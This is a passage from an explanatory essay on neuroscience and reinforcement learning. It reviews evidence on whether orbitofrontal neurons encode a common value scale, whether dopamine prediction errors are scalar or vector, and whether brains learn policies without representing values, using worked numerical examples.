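Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. They started from a 2016 experiment by Rich and Wallis, in which monkeys learned pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, with two pictures for each amount. A computer program could identify the amount on offer from OFC activity. But the neurons might have represented the four amounts as separate categories, without encoding which were larger.

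The stricter test is for **additivity**. The experimenter shows a monkey two pictures that each signal a 0.1 ml reward, in a combination it has never seen, and compares the neurons' response with their response to a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. The responses should match if the neurons encode value, but there is no reason they should if the neurons encode the identity of the pictures or outcomes. Hayden and Niv add that a match would be especially convincing if the response stayed the same when the monkey came to prefer a picture merely through repeated exposure. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run the test.

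Passing this test would rule out many other explanations, but neurons that measured the volume of juice would pass too, because two portions of 0.1 ml equal one of 0.2 ml in volume as well as in value. To show a common scale, the experimenter would have to combine different kinds of goods.

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory has done something close to that with bundles of two rewards. An experimenter can vary the amounts of both and find bundles that a monkey picks equally often, such as one with a lot of the first juice and a little of the second, and another with the opposite mix. Joining these bundles on a graph gives an indifference curve. The laboratory's page *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* reports that a single OFC neuron responded similarly to bundles on the same curve, although they contained different amounts of juice. It responded more strongly to preferred bundles, even when they contained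 less of one juice.

A neuron that measured the amount of one juice wouldn't behave like this, and on that point bundles are better evidence than the 0.1 ml test would be. But they don't fully answer Hayden and Niv's challenge. Equal responses along an indifference curve show that a neuron integrates two rewards in line with the monkey's ranking of bundles. They don't show that its response to an unfamiliar combination matches the sum of the parts, which the additivity test requires. The experimenters also define bundles as equal in value when the monkey chooses them equally often, so a preference cell would give the same result as a value cell.

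### Choices that fit a weighted sum, and neurons that don't

*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) presents probably the recent evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the common-currency view of the OFC. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each option appeared on a screen as a pair of bars, one for sweetness and one for probability, with five levels of each. An eye tracker recorded which bar the monkey was looking at.

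The monkeys completed 73 sessions, averaging more than a thousand trials each. A weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted their choices better than a model that multiplied the two, as standard theories of choice under risk would.

From the choices alone, then, the monkeys seemed to give each drink a single value. But a weighted sum is compatible with two different procedures. Let S and P be the levels of sweetness and probability, and let w and v be their weights. A monkey that works out a total for each drink picks drink 1 if

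wS₁ + vP₁ > wS₂ + vP₂

A monkey that compares the drinks one attribute at a time picks drink 1 if

w(S₁ − S₂) + v(P₁ − P₂) > 0

The second line is the first with the terms rearranged, so both monkeys always make the same choice. Suppose drink 1 scores 4 on sweetness and 2 on probability, drink 2 scores 2 and 5, and both weights are 1. The totals are 6 and 7, so drink 2 wins by 1. If we compare one attribute at a time, drink 1 is ahead by 2 on sweetness and behind by 3 on probability, so drink 2 still wins by 1.

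To find out which procedure the monkeys used, Perkins and Rich made taller mean better on some bars and worse on others. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and so did the two probability bars, even if one drink was better in both respects. Their accuracy didn't suffer when the sweetness and probability bars of the same drink followed opposite rules. This suggests that the monkeys were at least partly comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Their eyes also moved more often between bars for the same attribute than between the two bars of one drink.

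Perkins and Rich recorded 322 OFC neurons, 163 in one monkey and 159 in the other. If a neuron encodes the integrated value of a drink, both attributes should change its firing in the same direction. At any given time, about 10% of neurons showed this pattern for the drink that the monkey chose, and almost none did for the other drink. In contrast, 20–30% responded to a single attribute. The comparison looks fair, because the researchers set their statistical thresholds so that chance would produce either pattern equally often.

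The OFC cells' firing depended strongly on where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar, the cells tended to fire more if that attribute was good and less if the matching attribute of the other drink was good. When the monkey shifted its gaze to the matching bar, the pattern reversed. This looks like subtraction within one attribute, S₁ − S₂, where S₁ is always the bar in view. The more a neuron's firing rose with the attended attribute, the more it tended to fall with the matching one, with correlations of −0.47 when monkeys looked at sweetness and −0.86 when they looked at probability.

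No more than 10% of neurons significantly encoded any one of these gaze-related quantities. Still, the effect doesn't seem to be an artefact of where monkeys tend to look. Perkins and Rich simulated neurons that ignored gaze and ran them through the same analysis with the monkeys' real eye movements, and fewer than 1.5% of them showed the effect.

So an animal can choose as if it ranked goods on a single scale, even when most of the responsive neurons in the recorded area encode something else. A single value that predicts the animal's choices well is therefore not enough to show that the brain computed that value.

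Perkins and Rich show that the OFC mostly doesn't put a total on each option before comparing them. They don't show that the brain manages without a common scale, since it still has to combine the differences somewhere. The rearranged formula still contains w and v. If one option is ahead by 2 on sweetness and behind by 3 on probability, the monkey has to weigh one difference against the other, and that takes an exchange rate. Sripada similarly counts models that compare options one attribute at a time as evidence for a common currency, because they add up the results across attributes.

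The 10% of neurons that did combine both attributes may not be an input to the choice. Their signal appeared late and only for the chosen drink, so Perkins and Rich suspect that it reflects the outcome the monkey expects after deciding. This is consistent with the earlier concern about chosen value cells.

Their results are hard to reconcile with the action-cost recordings, in which offer values did seem to combine every relevant attribute. The display may partly explain the difference, because separate bars for each attribute make it easy to compare the options attribute by attribute. Perkins and Rich discuss another experiment that revealed attributes one at a time. When both attributes of the same option came first, OFC activity did resemble an integrated value. They suggest that the brain may integrate attributes when it has no other option to compare yet. If so, recordings from the same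 neurons can seem to support either side, depending on the layout of the screen. Data from two monkeys on one task can't establish which layout is closer to ordinary life.

### Switching the OFC off and turning it up

Recordings can't show whether the brain uses a signal. For that, researchers have to interfere with it.

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues gave rats a version of the juice task with flavoured food pellets. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, to silence the medial OFC on randomly chosen trials while the offers were on display. The rats' exchange rates between pellets and the consistency of their choices stayed the same. The group had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, which is further from the midline, and that had no effect either.

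This negative result is only as strong as the evidence that the silencing worked. One reviewer thought the tests had begun two or three weeks after surgery, too soon for the neurons to become fully sensitive to light, and the journal at first rejected the paper. Gardner and colleagues clarified that the tests began seven or eight weeks after surgery and ran for about eight more. They found no effect early, midway or late in that period. The same silencing did make the rats give up sooner on a task in which each reward takes more work than the last, although only by about two trials.

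Another reviewer pointed out that the decision in that control, whether a pellet is worth more lever presses, is itself a kind of economic choice, so the medial OFC seems to matter for some economic choices and not others. It may matter mainly when a comparison is new, and these rats were well practised. Gardner and colleagues looked at roughly the first 30% of each session, when a pair of pellets was least familiar, and again found no effect. But they agreed that this wasn't a fair test of the general idea.

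In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, by contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that mice chose between juices much as monkeys do, and that silencing the lateral orbital area severely disrupted those choices. The rat and mouse experiments differ in species, food and training, any of which might explain the conflicting results.

In experiments on monkeys published in 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tried using electrical stimulation to increase activity in the OFC as well as to disrupt it. The prediction for increased activity rests on range adaptation. In the earlier example, a cell's 20 extra spikes cover values from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 8, so one extra spike is worth 0.2 with the narrow range and 0.4 with the wide one. If a weak current adds the same number of spikes to the cells for both juices, it should add more value to the juice with the wider range, and the monkey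 should choose that juice more often.

As predicted, the shift in the monkeys' choices correlated with the difference between the two ranges (r of at least 0.34, over 96 sessions with two animals). In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back, changing only the ranges and keeping the juices and the electrode's position the same, and the shift typically changed in the predicted direction. Strong currents made the monkeys' choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

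This is good evidence that OFC activity influences choice, but weaker evidence that the brain compares goods on one scale of value. A cell that tracked only the number of drops of one juice, and adapted to the range in the same way, would lead to the same prediction.

Permanent damage to the OFC has mixed effects, according to Barack's review. Monkeys with OFC lesions can still learn which objects bring food and remember what they learned before the damage. After eating their fill of a favourite food, healthy monkeys usually switch to objects that bring something else, but monkeys with damage to the central OFC tend to keep picking the objects that bring the favourite. They seem to remember what was worth having but to have lost the ability to update that memory.

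### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, neither side denied that OFC activity often correlates with value or that the brain can work out values when it needs to. Hayden and Niv accept both points, but think that the brain seldom works out values and that animals often learn what to do without valuing the options. Sripada, who defends the common currency, claims only that it operates across many areas of psychology, with exceptions. One exception is when people use shortcuts, such as comparing options on the most important attribute and stopping if one is clearly ahead. Sripada concedes that a person following such a rule doesn't choose directly by the options' value.

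Sripada also allows that the currency may operate elsewhere, for instance in learning or in deciding which shortcut to use. That makes the hypothesis more plausible, but harder to refute with recordings from the OFC. Sripada does name conditions that would show it to be false, and describes the evidence overall as contested.

Researchers also disagree about whether the OFC's main function is to represent value. According to **task-state theory**, the region keeps track of where an animal is in a task and what can happen next. The theory could explain why OFC neurons also respond to the rules of a task. But Barack reports that monkeys with large OFC lesions performed normally on a task that required them to keep track of an unseen strategy, which is a problem for this theory too. Some researchers combine the two theories and propose that the OFC updates the values attached to task states.

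The vmPFC may be a better place to look for a common scale, since Perkins and Rich consider the evidence for comparison of integrated values stronger there than in the OFC. They also leave open what happens when two options have no attributes in common. Their monkeys could compare sweetness with sweetness, but someone choosing between an orange and a car, Hayden and Niv's example, has few shared attributes to compare. That person might accept or reject each option separately, or might need a single overall value for each. The common currency was supposed to explain such choices, but drinks that differ only in sweetness and probability can't show how the brain makes them.

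## Is dopamine's teaching signal a single number?

A brain has to learn from outcomes as well as choose between options. The brain signal that researchers most often compare to an AI's training signal comes from **dopamine neurons**, a small group of cells in the midbrain. They release dopamine across large parts of the front of the brain, above all in the striatum, where it changes the strength of connections between cells. If they sent the same signal to every target, it would be close to the single number that trains a simple reinforcement-learning agent.

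### The classic finding

*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error. When an animal gets food or drink without warning, 75–80% of these neurons fire a burst within a tenth of a second. If the animal fully expected the reward, they don't respond to it. If the reward is smaller than expected or doesn't arrive, their firing drops.

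δ, the prediction error from the first section, behaves this way. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, an unexpected drop gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1. Once a monkey has learned that a light always comes before the juice, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light appears. The juice itself then gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing drop gives 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz reports that 60–75% of dopamine neurons also respond to predictive signals like the light.

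Dopamine neurons can lower their firing rate less than they can raise it, because they fire only three to five times a second at rest. An unexpectedly good outcome can triple that rate, while an unexpectedly bad one can at most reduce it to zero. But the length of the pause in firing varies with the size of the negative error, so the neurons can still signal how much worse the outcome was than expected.

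The formula also predicts a slightly negative error, γV − V, when an animal's expectation stays constant at V and no reward comes. With γ at 0.9, the error is −0.1 when V is 1 and −0.2 when V is 2. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated striatal cells whose activity drives dopamine neurons. During long stimulation, the dopamine response settled below its baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was faster. This is good evidence that the circuit does this calculation, although researchers still argue about how well the theory describes what animals learn.

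### Different rewards on one scale

A prediction error can only be a single number if the brain first puts different rewards on one scale. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz tested whether it does in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (2014), using two monkeys and six pictures. Each picture predicted blackcurrant juice, another juice, or an even chance of either. Each of these three options had a safe picture, which always led to 0.45 ml, and a risky one, which led to 0.3 or 0.6 ml with equal probability.

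All six pictures therefore predicted the same volume of juice on average, and a neuron that tracked only expected volume would have responded to them equally. But the monkeys valued the pictures differently, because both preferred blackcurrant and one also liked risk. Lak and colleagues measured each picture's value to each monkey as the amount of blackcurrant juice the monkey would accept in its place.

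They then recorded 77 dopamine neurons while the pictures appeared one at a time. Two-thirds of the neurons fired more for pictures worth more on this scale. Pictures of similar worth produced indistinguishable responses, even when they predicted different juices or risks. Across the neurons, worth explained a little over a quarter of the variation in firing.

Schultz's laboratory later looked at single trials. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that left them worse off if they bid more or less than the juice was worth to them. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids.

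Showing one picture at a time removes the effect of a neighbouring option, one of Hayden and Niv's concerns about OFC recordings. But the scale still comes from choices, so the relativity problem they raised applies here too. The range of goods is also narrow. Lak and colleagues did compare juice with banana, but *Reward Bases*, a later modelling paper, notes that this test used 19 neurons from one monkey.

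### Lists of rewards, predictions and errors

Most dopamine neurons respond similarly to reward in simple tasks, but their activity varies a great deal in richer ones. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found that when mice learned that a sound predicted a reward, different sets of dopamine cells represented sounds, movements and rewards in different ways and sent their signals to different parts of the brain.

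It is tempting to conclude that the brain has a vector reward. But a learning system has at least three places where a list could replace a single number. For the robot that needs food and water, they would be:

| What is a list | Example | Does it require more than one reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | (1, 0) for a meal and (0, 1) for a drink | Yes |
| The predictions | Reward expected in the next few steps, and reward expected in the long run | No |
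| The errors | One correction for the part of the prediction that comes from thirst, another for the part that comes from location | No |

An agent with a vector reward will usually have lists of predictions and errors, with one of each for every objective. But an agent with a scalar reward can have lists of predictions and errors too, so a list of errors doesn't prove that the reward is a vector. Recordings of dopamine neurons mostly reveal errors, and researchers have to infer the kind of reward from them.

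### Splitting one error between features

An agent's prediction of reward often adds up contributions from several features of its situation. A mouse in a maze might expect some reward because of where it is and some because of what it has seen. The **feature-specific model** supposes that each dopamine neuron receives mainly one of these contributions and computes its own error from it:

δᵢ = R/N + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

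Here Vᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and each of the N neurons gets an equal share of the reward R. Suppose one feature predicts 0.6 and another 0.1, and then a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. The errors are:

- for the first feature, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1
- for the second feature, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

One neuron fires less and the other fires more in response to the same drop of water, even though the reward is a single number. Their two errors still add up to 0.3, which is the ordinary error, a reward of 1 minus a total prediction of 0.7.

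What the mouse learns depends on whether the errors mix before they reach the striatum. If they do, the total error of 0.3 updates the predictions from both features. Assuming both predictions change equally fast, they end up at 0.75 and 0.25. If each error updates only its own feature's prediction, both end up at 0.5. The predictions add up to 1 in both cases, but the credit is divided differently between the features. Mixing seems plausible, because a single dopamine neuron's branches can reach up to 5% of the striatum, and the dopamine it releases then spreads further.

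The model's developers compared it with recordings of 303 dopamine neurons from 20 mice. The mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides, then earned water by turning towards the side that had more towers. During the run, different neurons responded to the mouse's position, its angle of view or the towers on one side. When the water came, most responded similarly. The model predicts both results. Before the reward, R is zero, so each neuron's response reflects only changes in its own feature. When the reward comes, they all receive a share of the same R.

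Neurons that respond to towers might be reacting only to what the mouse sees. To check, the researchers compared responses to towers on the side that was ahead in the count, which make a correct choice more likely, with responses to towers on the side that was behind, which make it less likely. Neurons that preferred towers on one side responded much more strongly to them when that side was already ahead, as they should if they carry a share of a prediction error.

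The model may be too flexible, because almost any dopamine response could reflect some feature. It predicts more specifically that the response should also depend on what the feature implies about reward, but few experiments have tested this. Some dopamine signals in the dorsomedial striatum contradict this prediction because they follow the direction of an animal's movement regardless of what it implies about reward. These signals may be errors about actions. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual signals in dopamine cells that project to the same region. The visual signals fit the model, but they could come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, instead of through the circuit that the model assumes.

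### Predicting more than an average

An ordinary value is an average, so a certain 6 drops of water has the same value as an even chance of 2 or 10. **Distributional reinforcement learning** instead learns the probability of each possible reward. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) credit this method with large gains in machine learning. They recorded from the striatum of mice to look for a similar code.

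One way to learn a distribution is to have many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently. Take the even chance of 2 or 10 drops:

| Predictor | Settles at | Error when 6 drops arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Counts bad surprises three times as heavily | 4 | +2 |
| Counts both equally | 6 | 0 |
| Counts good surprises three times as heavily | 8 | −2 |

The optimistic predictor settles at 8 because a good surprise of 2, counted three times, balances a bad surprise of 6. The same 6 drops make one neuron signal a pleasant surprise and another a disappointment. Together, the predictors carry information about the spread of rewards that a single average loses.

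The predictors can also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) taught mice that each of four smells meant water would come after a particular delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. They recorded 50 dopamine neurons from eight mice. As the delay grew, the response to the smell fell steeply in some neurons and gradually in others. A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in another task, so the discount factor seems to be a property of the cell.

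An agent with several discount factors can work out both the size of a reward and its delay. With γ at 0.5 per second, 1 drop after one second and 2 drops after two seconds both have a value of 0.5, so an agent with only that discount factor can't tell them apart. With γ at 0.9, the values are 0.9 and 1.62, so an agent that keeps both predictions can distinguish the two rewards. Masset and colleagues recovered the expected delay from the neurons' combined responses better than they could with a model that gave every neuron the same discount.

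A mixture of discount factors may also explain why animals don't discount at a constant rate. Schultz describes monkeys for whom a reward lost 25% of its value when the delay rose from 2 seconds to 4, 50% at 8 seconds and 75% at 16. A constant rate that matched the first loss would give losses of about 58% and 87% at the longer delays. Averaging predictors that discount at different rates produces the slower decline, because the values from the fast-discounting predictors shrink first and the average then depends mostly on the slow-discounting ones.

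The brain regions that receive dopamine may need teaching signals with different time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, dopamine in the ventral striatum carried prediction errors based on longer time horizons than dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, with the dorsomedial striatum in between. A brain that controls both quick movements and long searches for food would probably benefit from all of these horizons.

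*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. A release from the researchers' institute, the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), describes a population code for when a reward might arrive and how big it might be. Such a code could distinguish an even chance of "2 drops soon or 10 drops later" from an even chance of "10 drops soon or 2 drops later", which separate lists of sizes and delays can't do.

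All these codes carry more information than a single value, but each still predicts amounts of one reward. In Masset and colleagues' model, every predictor receives the same reward, R, and the predictors differ only in their discount factor, γ. An engineer could train an agent that makes a hundred such predictions on one scalar reward.

### Telling a paw which way it missed

Suppose a mouse reaches for a food pellet and its paw ends up 2 cm too far left and 1 cm too low. A single error could be the distance to the pellet, about 2.2 cm, but that doesn't show which way to correct the movement, whereas separate horizontal and vertical errors would.

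In *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, Wärnberg and Kumar (2023) asked whether dopamine could deliver such a list when it spreads so widely. They simulated a network modelled on the striatum and neighbouring brain regions that had to learn a four-dimensional pattern. Four dopamine neurons each carried the error in one dimension. Each released dopamine at ten random points, so every striatal cell received a blend of the four errors.

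The blending did little harm. Different cells received different blends, and the connections leading out of the striatum adjusted to them during training. After 5,000 presentations, the network with blended errors performed much better than one that sent every striatal cell the same signal. The single-signal network did no better than a network whose striatum didn't learn at all. The advantage of blended errors disappeared if the dopamine spread so far that all the blends became the same, or so little that it hardly reached any cells.

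The simulation shows that diffuse wiring doesn't rule out vector errors. It isn't evidence that brains use them, because Wärnberg and Kumar assumed that the midbrain already had the four errors. A real mouse would have to compute them, and its brain has no signal specifying the correct movement to compare with the one it made.

Their network also minimised a single number, half the sum of the four squared errors. The four-part signal came from working out how each dimension affected that number. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, does the same on a larger scale, turning one number into a separate correction for every connection. A brain that learns from vector errors could therefore still be pursuing one scalar goal.

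### Errors when there is no reward

Some findings are harder to fit into this picture. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in 14 rats as they experienced pairs of cues unconnected with food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, all four cues produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts faded with repetition, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C.

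If dopamine neurons predict only reward, none of this should happen. Reward was zero throughout, so the expected reward and the prediction error should also have been zero, and splitting that error between features would still give zero for each.

Novelty could explain the general fading but not the difference between the cues. When Costa and colleagues reversed the order for five other rats, so that B came before A, the responses to B and D returned at once. In another six rats, they changed the pairings so that A led to D and C led to B. The dopamine response returned in these rats too, even though they had heard every cue many times and still heard a second cue after the first.

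The scalar account wouldn't easily explain the swap, even if new or surprising events were slightly rewarding in themselves. A would then predict the small reward that B brings, which would explain the weaker response to B and its return when B came first. But D was as familiar as B, so it should have been worth just as much. To explain the swap, the extra reward would have to depend on which cue the rat expected, so the brain would still need to predict cues as well as reward.

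Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found similar prediction errors about the rewards themselves. Rats collected chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. When the flavour changed but the number of drops stayed the same, dopamine neurons briefly fired more. A hidden preference for one flavour probably doesn't explain this, because switches to the less preferred flavour should have disappointed the rats, but firing rose for both the large and the small reward.

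The response to flavour depended on the OFC. In rats with OFC damage on the recorded side, dopamine neurons kept firing strongly to the new flavour long after the response had faded in healthy rats, as if the change were still surprising. The damage affected responses to extra drops much less. This fits the view, discussed in the previous section, that the OFC represents which outcome is coming more than how much it is worth.

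These results count against the claim that dopamine errors concern only reward, but they don't show that the reward is a vector. A brain could learn what tends to follow what, learn separately what each thing is worth, and multiply the two. If B always follows A and B turns out to be worth 1, then with a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 0.9, even if A has never been paired with food.

Costa and colleagues' rats seem to have done something like this. After the neutral pairings, the rats learned that B brought food. In a final test, healthy rats checked the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had ever come with food. Rats with a silenced lateral OFC still responded more to B than to D, but did not distinguish A from C. Errors about neutral cues apparently helped the healthy rats work out an ordinary value later.

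Costa and colleagues' measurements also don't establish that the errors form a list. Their sensors picked up the total dopamine near the tip of a fibre, which gives one number for each site. A general surprise signal could produce the same measurements, with the surrounding cells supplying the information about which cue had appeared. However, Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which the firing also reflected which reward had unexpectedly arrived.

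### Different responses to the outcome itself

The feature-specific model gives every neuron a share of the same reward, so it can't explain why some neurons respond to the outcome itself in opposite ways. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists reports of mammalian dopamine neurons that signal good outcomes, bad outcomes or threats, often depending on which part of the striatum they project to. If an air puff in the face excites one group of neurons and inhibits another, the two groups can't both be computing errors from equal shares of one scalar reward.

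Schultz thinks experimenters have overestimated how many dopamine neurons respond to bad outcomes. In some studies, 35–65% fired at a cue that predicted something unpleasant, but only 5–15% fired at the unpleasant event itself. He suspects the neurons reacted before the brain had identified the cue. When researchers replaced the visual reward cue with a sound but kept the visual warning the same, the share of neurons that fired at the warning fell from 65% to under 15%.

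Punishment does excite a small group of cells, but rewards and other events excite them too, so they may signal that something important has happened. Schultz adds that if these cells computed a separate prediction error for punishment, they should fire less when a punishment is milder than expected, and they don't seem to.

Stronger evidence for a vector reward would be separate errors for separate goods, with some neurons comparing food with expected food and others comparing water with expected water. The *Reward Bases* model includes errors of this kind. Its developers found only one published data set that could test it, Lak and colleagues' recordings of 19 individual dopamine neurons during a task with different types of reward.

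## Can choices be learned without representing values?

In most of the examples so far, the prediction error corrected an estimate of value, which the agent could then use to choose. An agent can also use the error to change its choices directly, without estimating what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv propose that brains often learn this way. If they are right, an animal could learn from reward which juice to pick without representing the value of either juice.

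### One update of a policy

**Policy-gradient methods** adjust a policy in whichever direction increases reward. In a simple version, the agent stores a number for each action, called a preference. With two actions and preferences H₁ and H₂, the probability of taking the first is:

P₁ = e^(H₁) / (e^(H₁) + e^(H₂))

Only the difference between the preferences matters. Suppose both start at 0, so the agent takes each action half the time. The first action pays 3 and the second pays 1, though the agent doesn't know this. It compares each reward with a baseline of 2, the average reward from choosing at random. After each try, the preferences change by these amounts:

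- for the action it tried: learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − that action's probability)
- for the other action: −learning rate × (reward − baseline) × the other action's probability

With a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

| Action tried | Reward − baseline | Change in first preference | Change in second preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 | −0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05 |
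| Second | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = +0.05 | 0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.05 |

Whichever action the agent tries, its preference for the first action rises by 0.05 and its preference for the second falls by 0.05, so the probability of taking the first goes from 50% to about 52.5%.

Adding 100 to both rewards and to the baseline leaves the differences at 1 and −1, so the preferences change exactly as before. An agent that earns 103 or 101 ends up with the same preferences as one that earns 3 or 1, which means the preferences don't represent how good either action is in absolute terms.

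The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. With a baseline of 0, trying the first action raises its preference by 0.15 and trying the second lowers the first action's preference by 0.05, so the average change is still 0.05. But if the rewards were 103 and 101 and the baseline were still 0, a single try would shift each preference by about 5, and the agent would almost certainly get stuck on whichever action it tried first.

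The preferences partly reflect how much better one action is. If the rewards were 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 1, each change would be twice as large. But practice also widens the gap between the preferences. On average, 200 tries with rewards of 3 and 1 leave about the same gap as 100 tries with rewards of 4 and 0. So the preferences alone don't show whether the first action's reward is much larger or the agent has just had a lot of practice.

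### Adding a critic

**Actor-critic methods** learn the baseline as they go. One component, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and another, the actor, holds the preferences. Each step of learning goes like this:

1. The actor picks an action according to its preferences.
2. The critic computes the prediction error from the reward and its estimates for the old and new states.
3. The critic uses the error to correct its estimate for the old state.
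4. The actor raises its preference for the action it took if the error was positive, and lowers it if the error was negative.

The critic's estimate is an average of the rewards for the actions, weighted by how often the actor takes each one. In the example, the first action yields 3 and the second yields 1, so the estimate is 2 when the actor takes both equally often and 2.8 once it takes the first 90% of the time. Neither the actor nor the critic stores the reward for each action.

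Hayden and Niv illustrate the loss with four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn always to take the third, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action is just as good, yet it has the same weight as the worst. Chance determines which of the two best actions the actor comes to prefer. If it picks the third more often early on, while its average reward is still below 3 drops, each pick strengthens that preference. Once it always gets 3 drops, the error is zero and nothing moves the weights back towards an even split.

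Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. Their correlation with the number of drops is about 0.67, so an experimenter could easily mistake a neuron carrying these weights for one that roughly encodes value.

### Preferences or values in people?

In the worked example, the result of one action changed the preferences for both actions, in opposite directions. A standard learner of action values would update only the value of the action that produced the result. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, used this difference to look for policy learning in people. They scanned participants who chose between two options and then saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid.

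Li and Daw found that obtained and forgone rewards had opposite effects on activity in the striatum. They detected no effect of how much reward the participants had expected. If the activity reflected an error in the predicted value of the chosen option, it should have been smaller when participants expected the reward, so it looked more like a signal for adjusting relative preferences.

The failure to find an effect of expectation is the weaker half of this evidence, because a scan can easily miss a real effect. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports that the striatal signal rose with the difference between the two outcomes and fell when people expected the chosen option to do relatively well. A prediction error about relative value would follow the same pattern.

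Values and preferences also differ in how well they carry over to new choices. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, taught people to choose within fixed pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol had a 75% chance of winning money and the other had a 25% chance. In others, the symbols had the same chances of losing money. Afterwards, people chose between new combinations of symbols drawn from all the pairs.

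| Symbol | Expected result | Average for its pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | +37.5 cents | +25 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Unlikely win | +12.5 cents | +25 cents | −12.5 cents |
| Unlikely loss | −12.5 cents | −25 cents | +12.5 cents |
| Likely loss | −37.5 cents | −25 cents | −12.5 cents |

When training had shown people the results of both symbols in a pair, they later chose the unlikely loss more often than the unlikely win. Someone who had learned the value of each symbol would favour the unlikely win. Hayden and Niv see the preference for the unlikely loss as a sign of policy learning, because that symbol had been the right choice in its pair and the unlikely win had been the wrong one.

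Palminteri and colleagues interpret the result differently. In training, people had picked the likely win and the unlikely loss about equally often. If they had learned only a policy, they should have treated those two symbols alike in the later test, yet they chose the likely win more often. Their choices fell between what absolute values and a pure policy would predict. A model in which people partly judge each symbol against the average for its pair fitted the choices better than one with absolute values, and also accounted better for activity in the vmPFC and striatum.

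Relative values help explain how people learn to avoid losses. Losing nothing is worth 0, which seems unlikely to reinforce a choice, but it is 25 cents better than the average outcome for a losing pair. The experiment is therefore good evidence against values that don't depend on context, but poor evidence that people learn without values.

Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, looked for both kinds of learning at once. Suppose an agent has finished learning about the earlier actions, which give rewards of 3 and 1, but still takes each half the time. When the first action gives 3, a critic that predicted the average reward of 2 computes an error of 1, while a system that had learned action values predicted 3, so its error is 0. In most experiments these two errors rise and fall together, so Colas and colleagues separated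 them with a task in which people sometimes chose an action and sometimes just watched, with both leading to the same later stages.

Colas and colleagues tested 39 people and excluded four whose choices didn't respond to outcomes. In the other 35, both errors appeared in the ventral striatum. Among the 20 best learners, the error about states also appeared in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, but responses there to the two errors did not differ significantly. A model that combined an actor, a critic and action values fitted people's choices best, though only marginally better than a model with action values alone. They conclude that the brain runs both systems in parallel, which their scans support more strongly than their behavioural data do.

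Animal studies are split as well. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that direct policy learning explained animals' behaviour better than value learning did, in a task where a cue came shortly before a reward. But *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that models with action values captured the main features of the dopamine signals. *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum* also reports signals for action value, in 20.7% of dorsolateral and 9.0% of dorsomedial neurons around the time of reward. The juice example shows that some of those neurons might carry preferences instead, but someone would have to test that.

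### Is there still a currency during learning?

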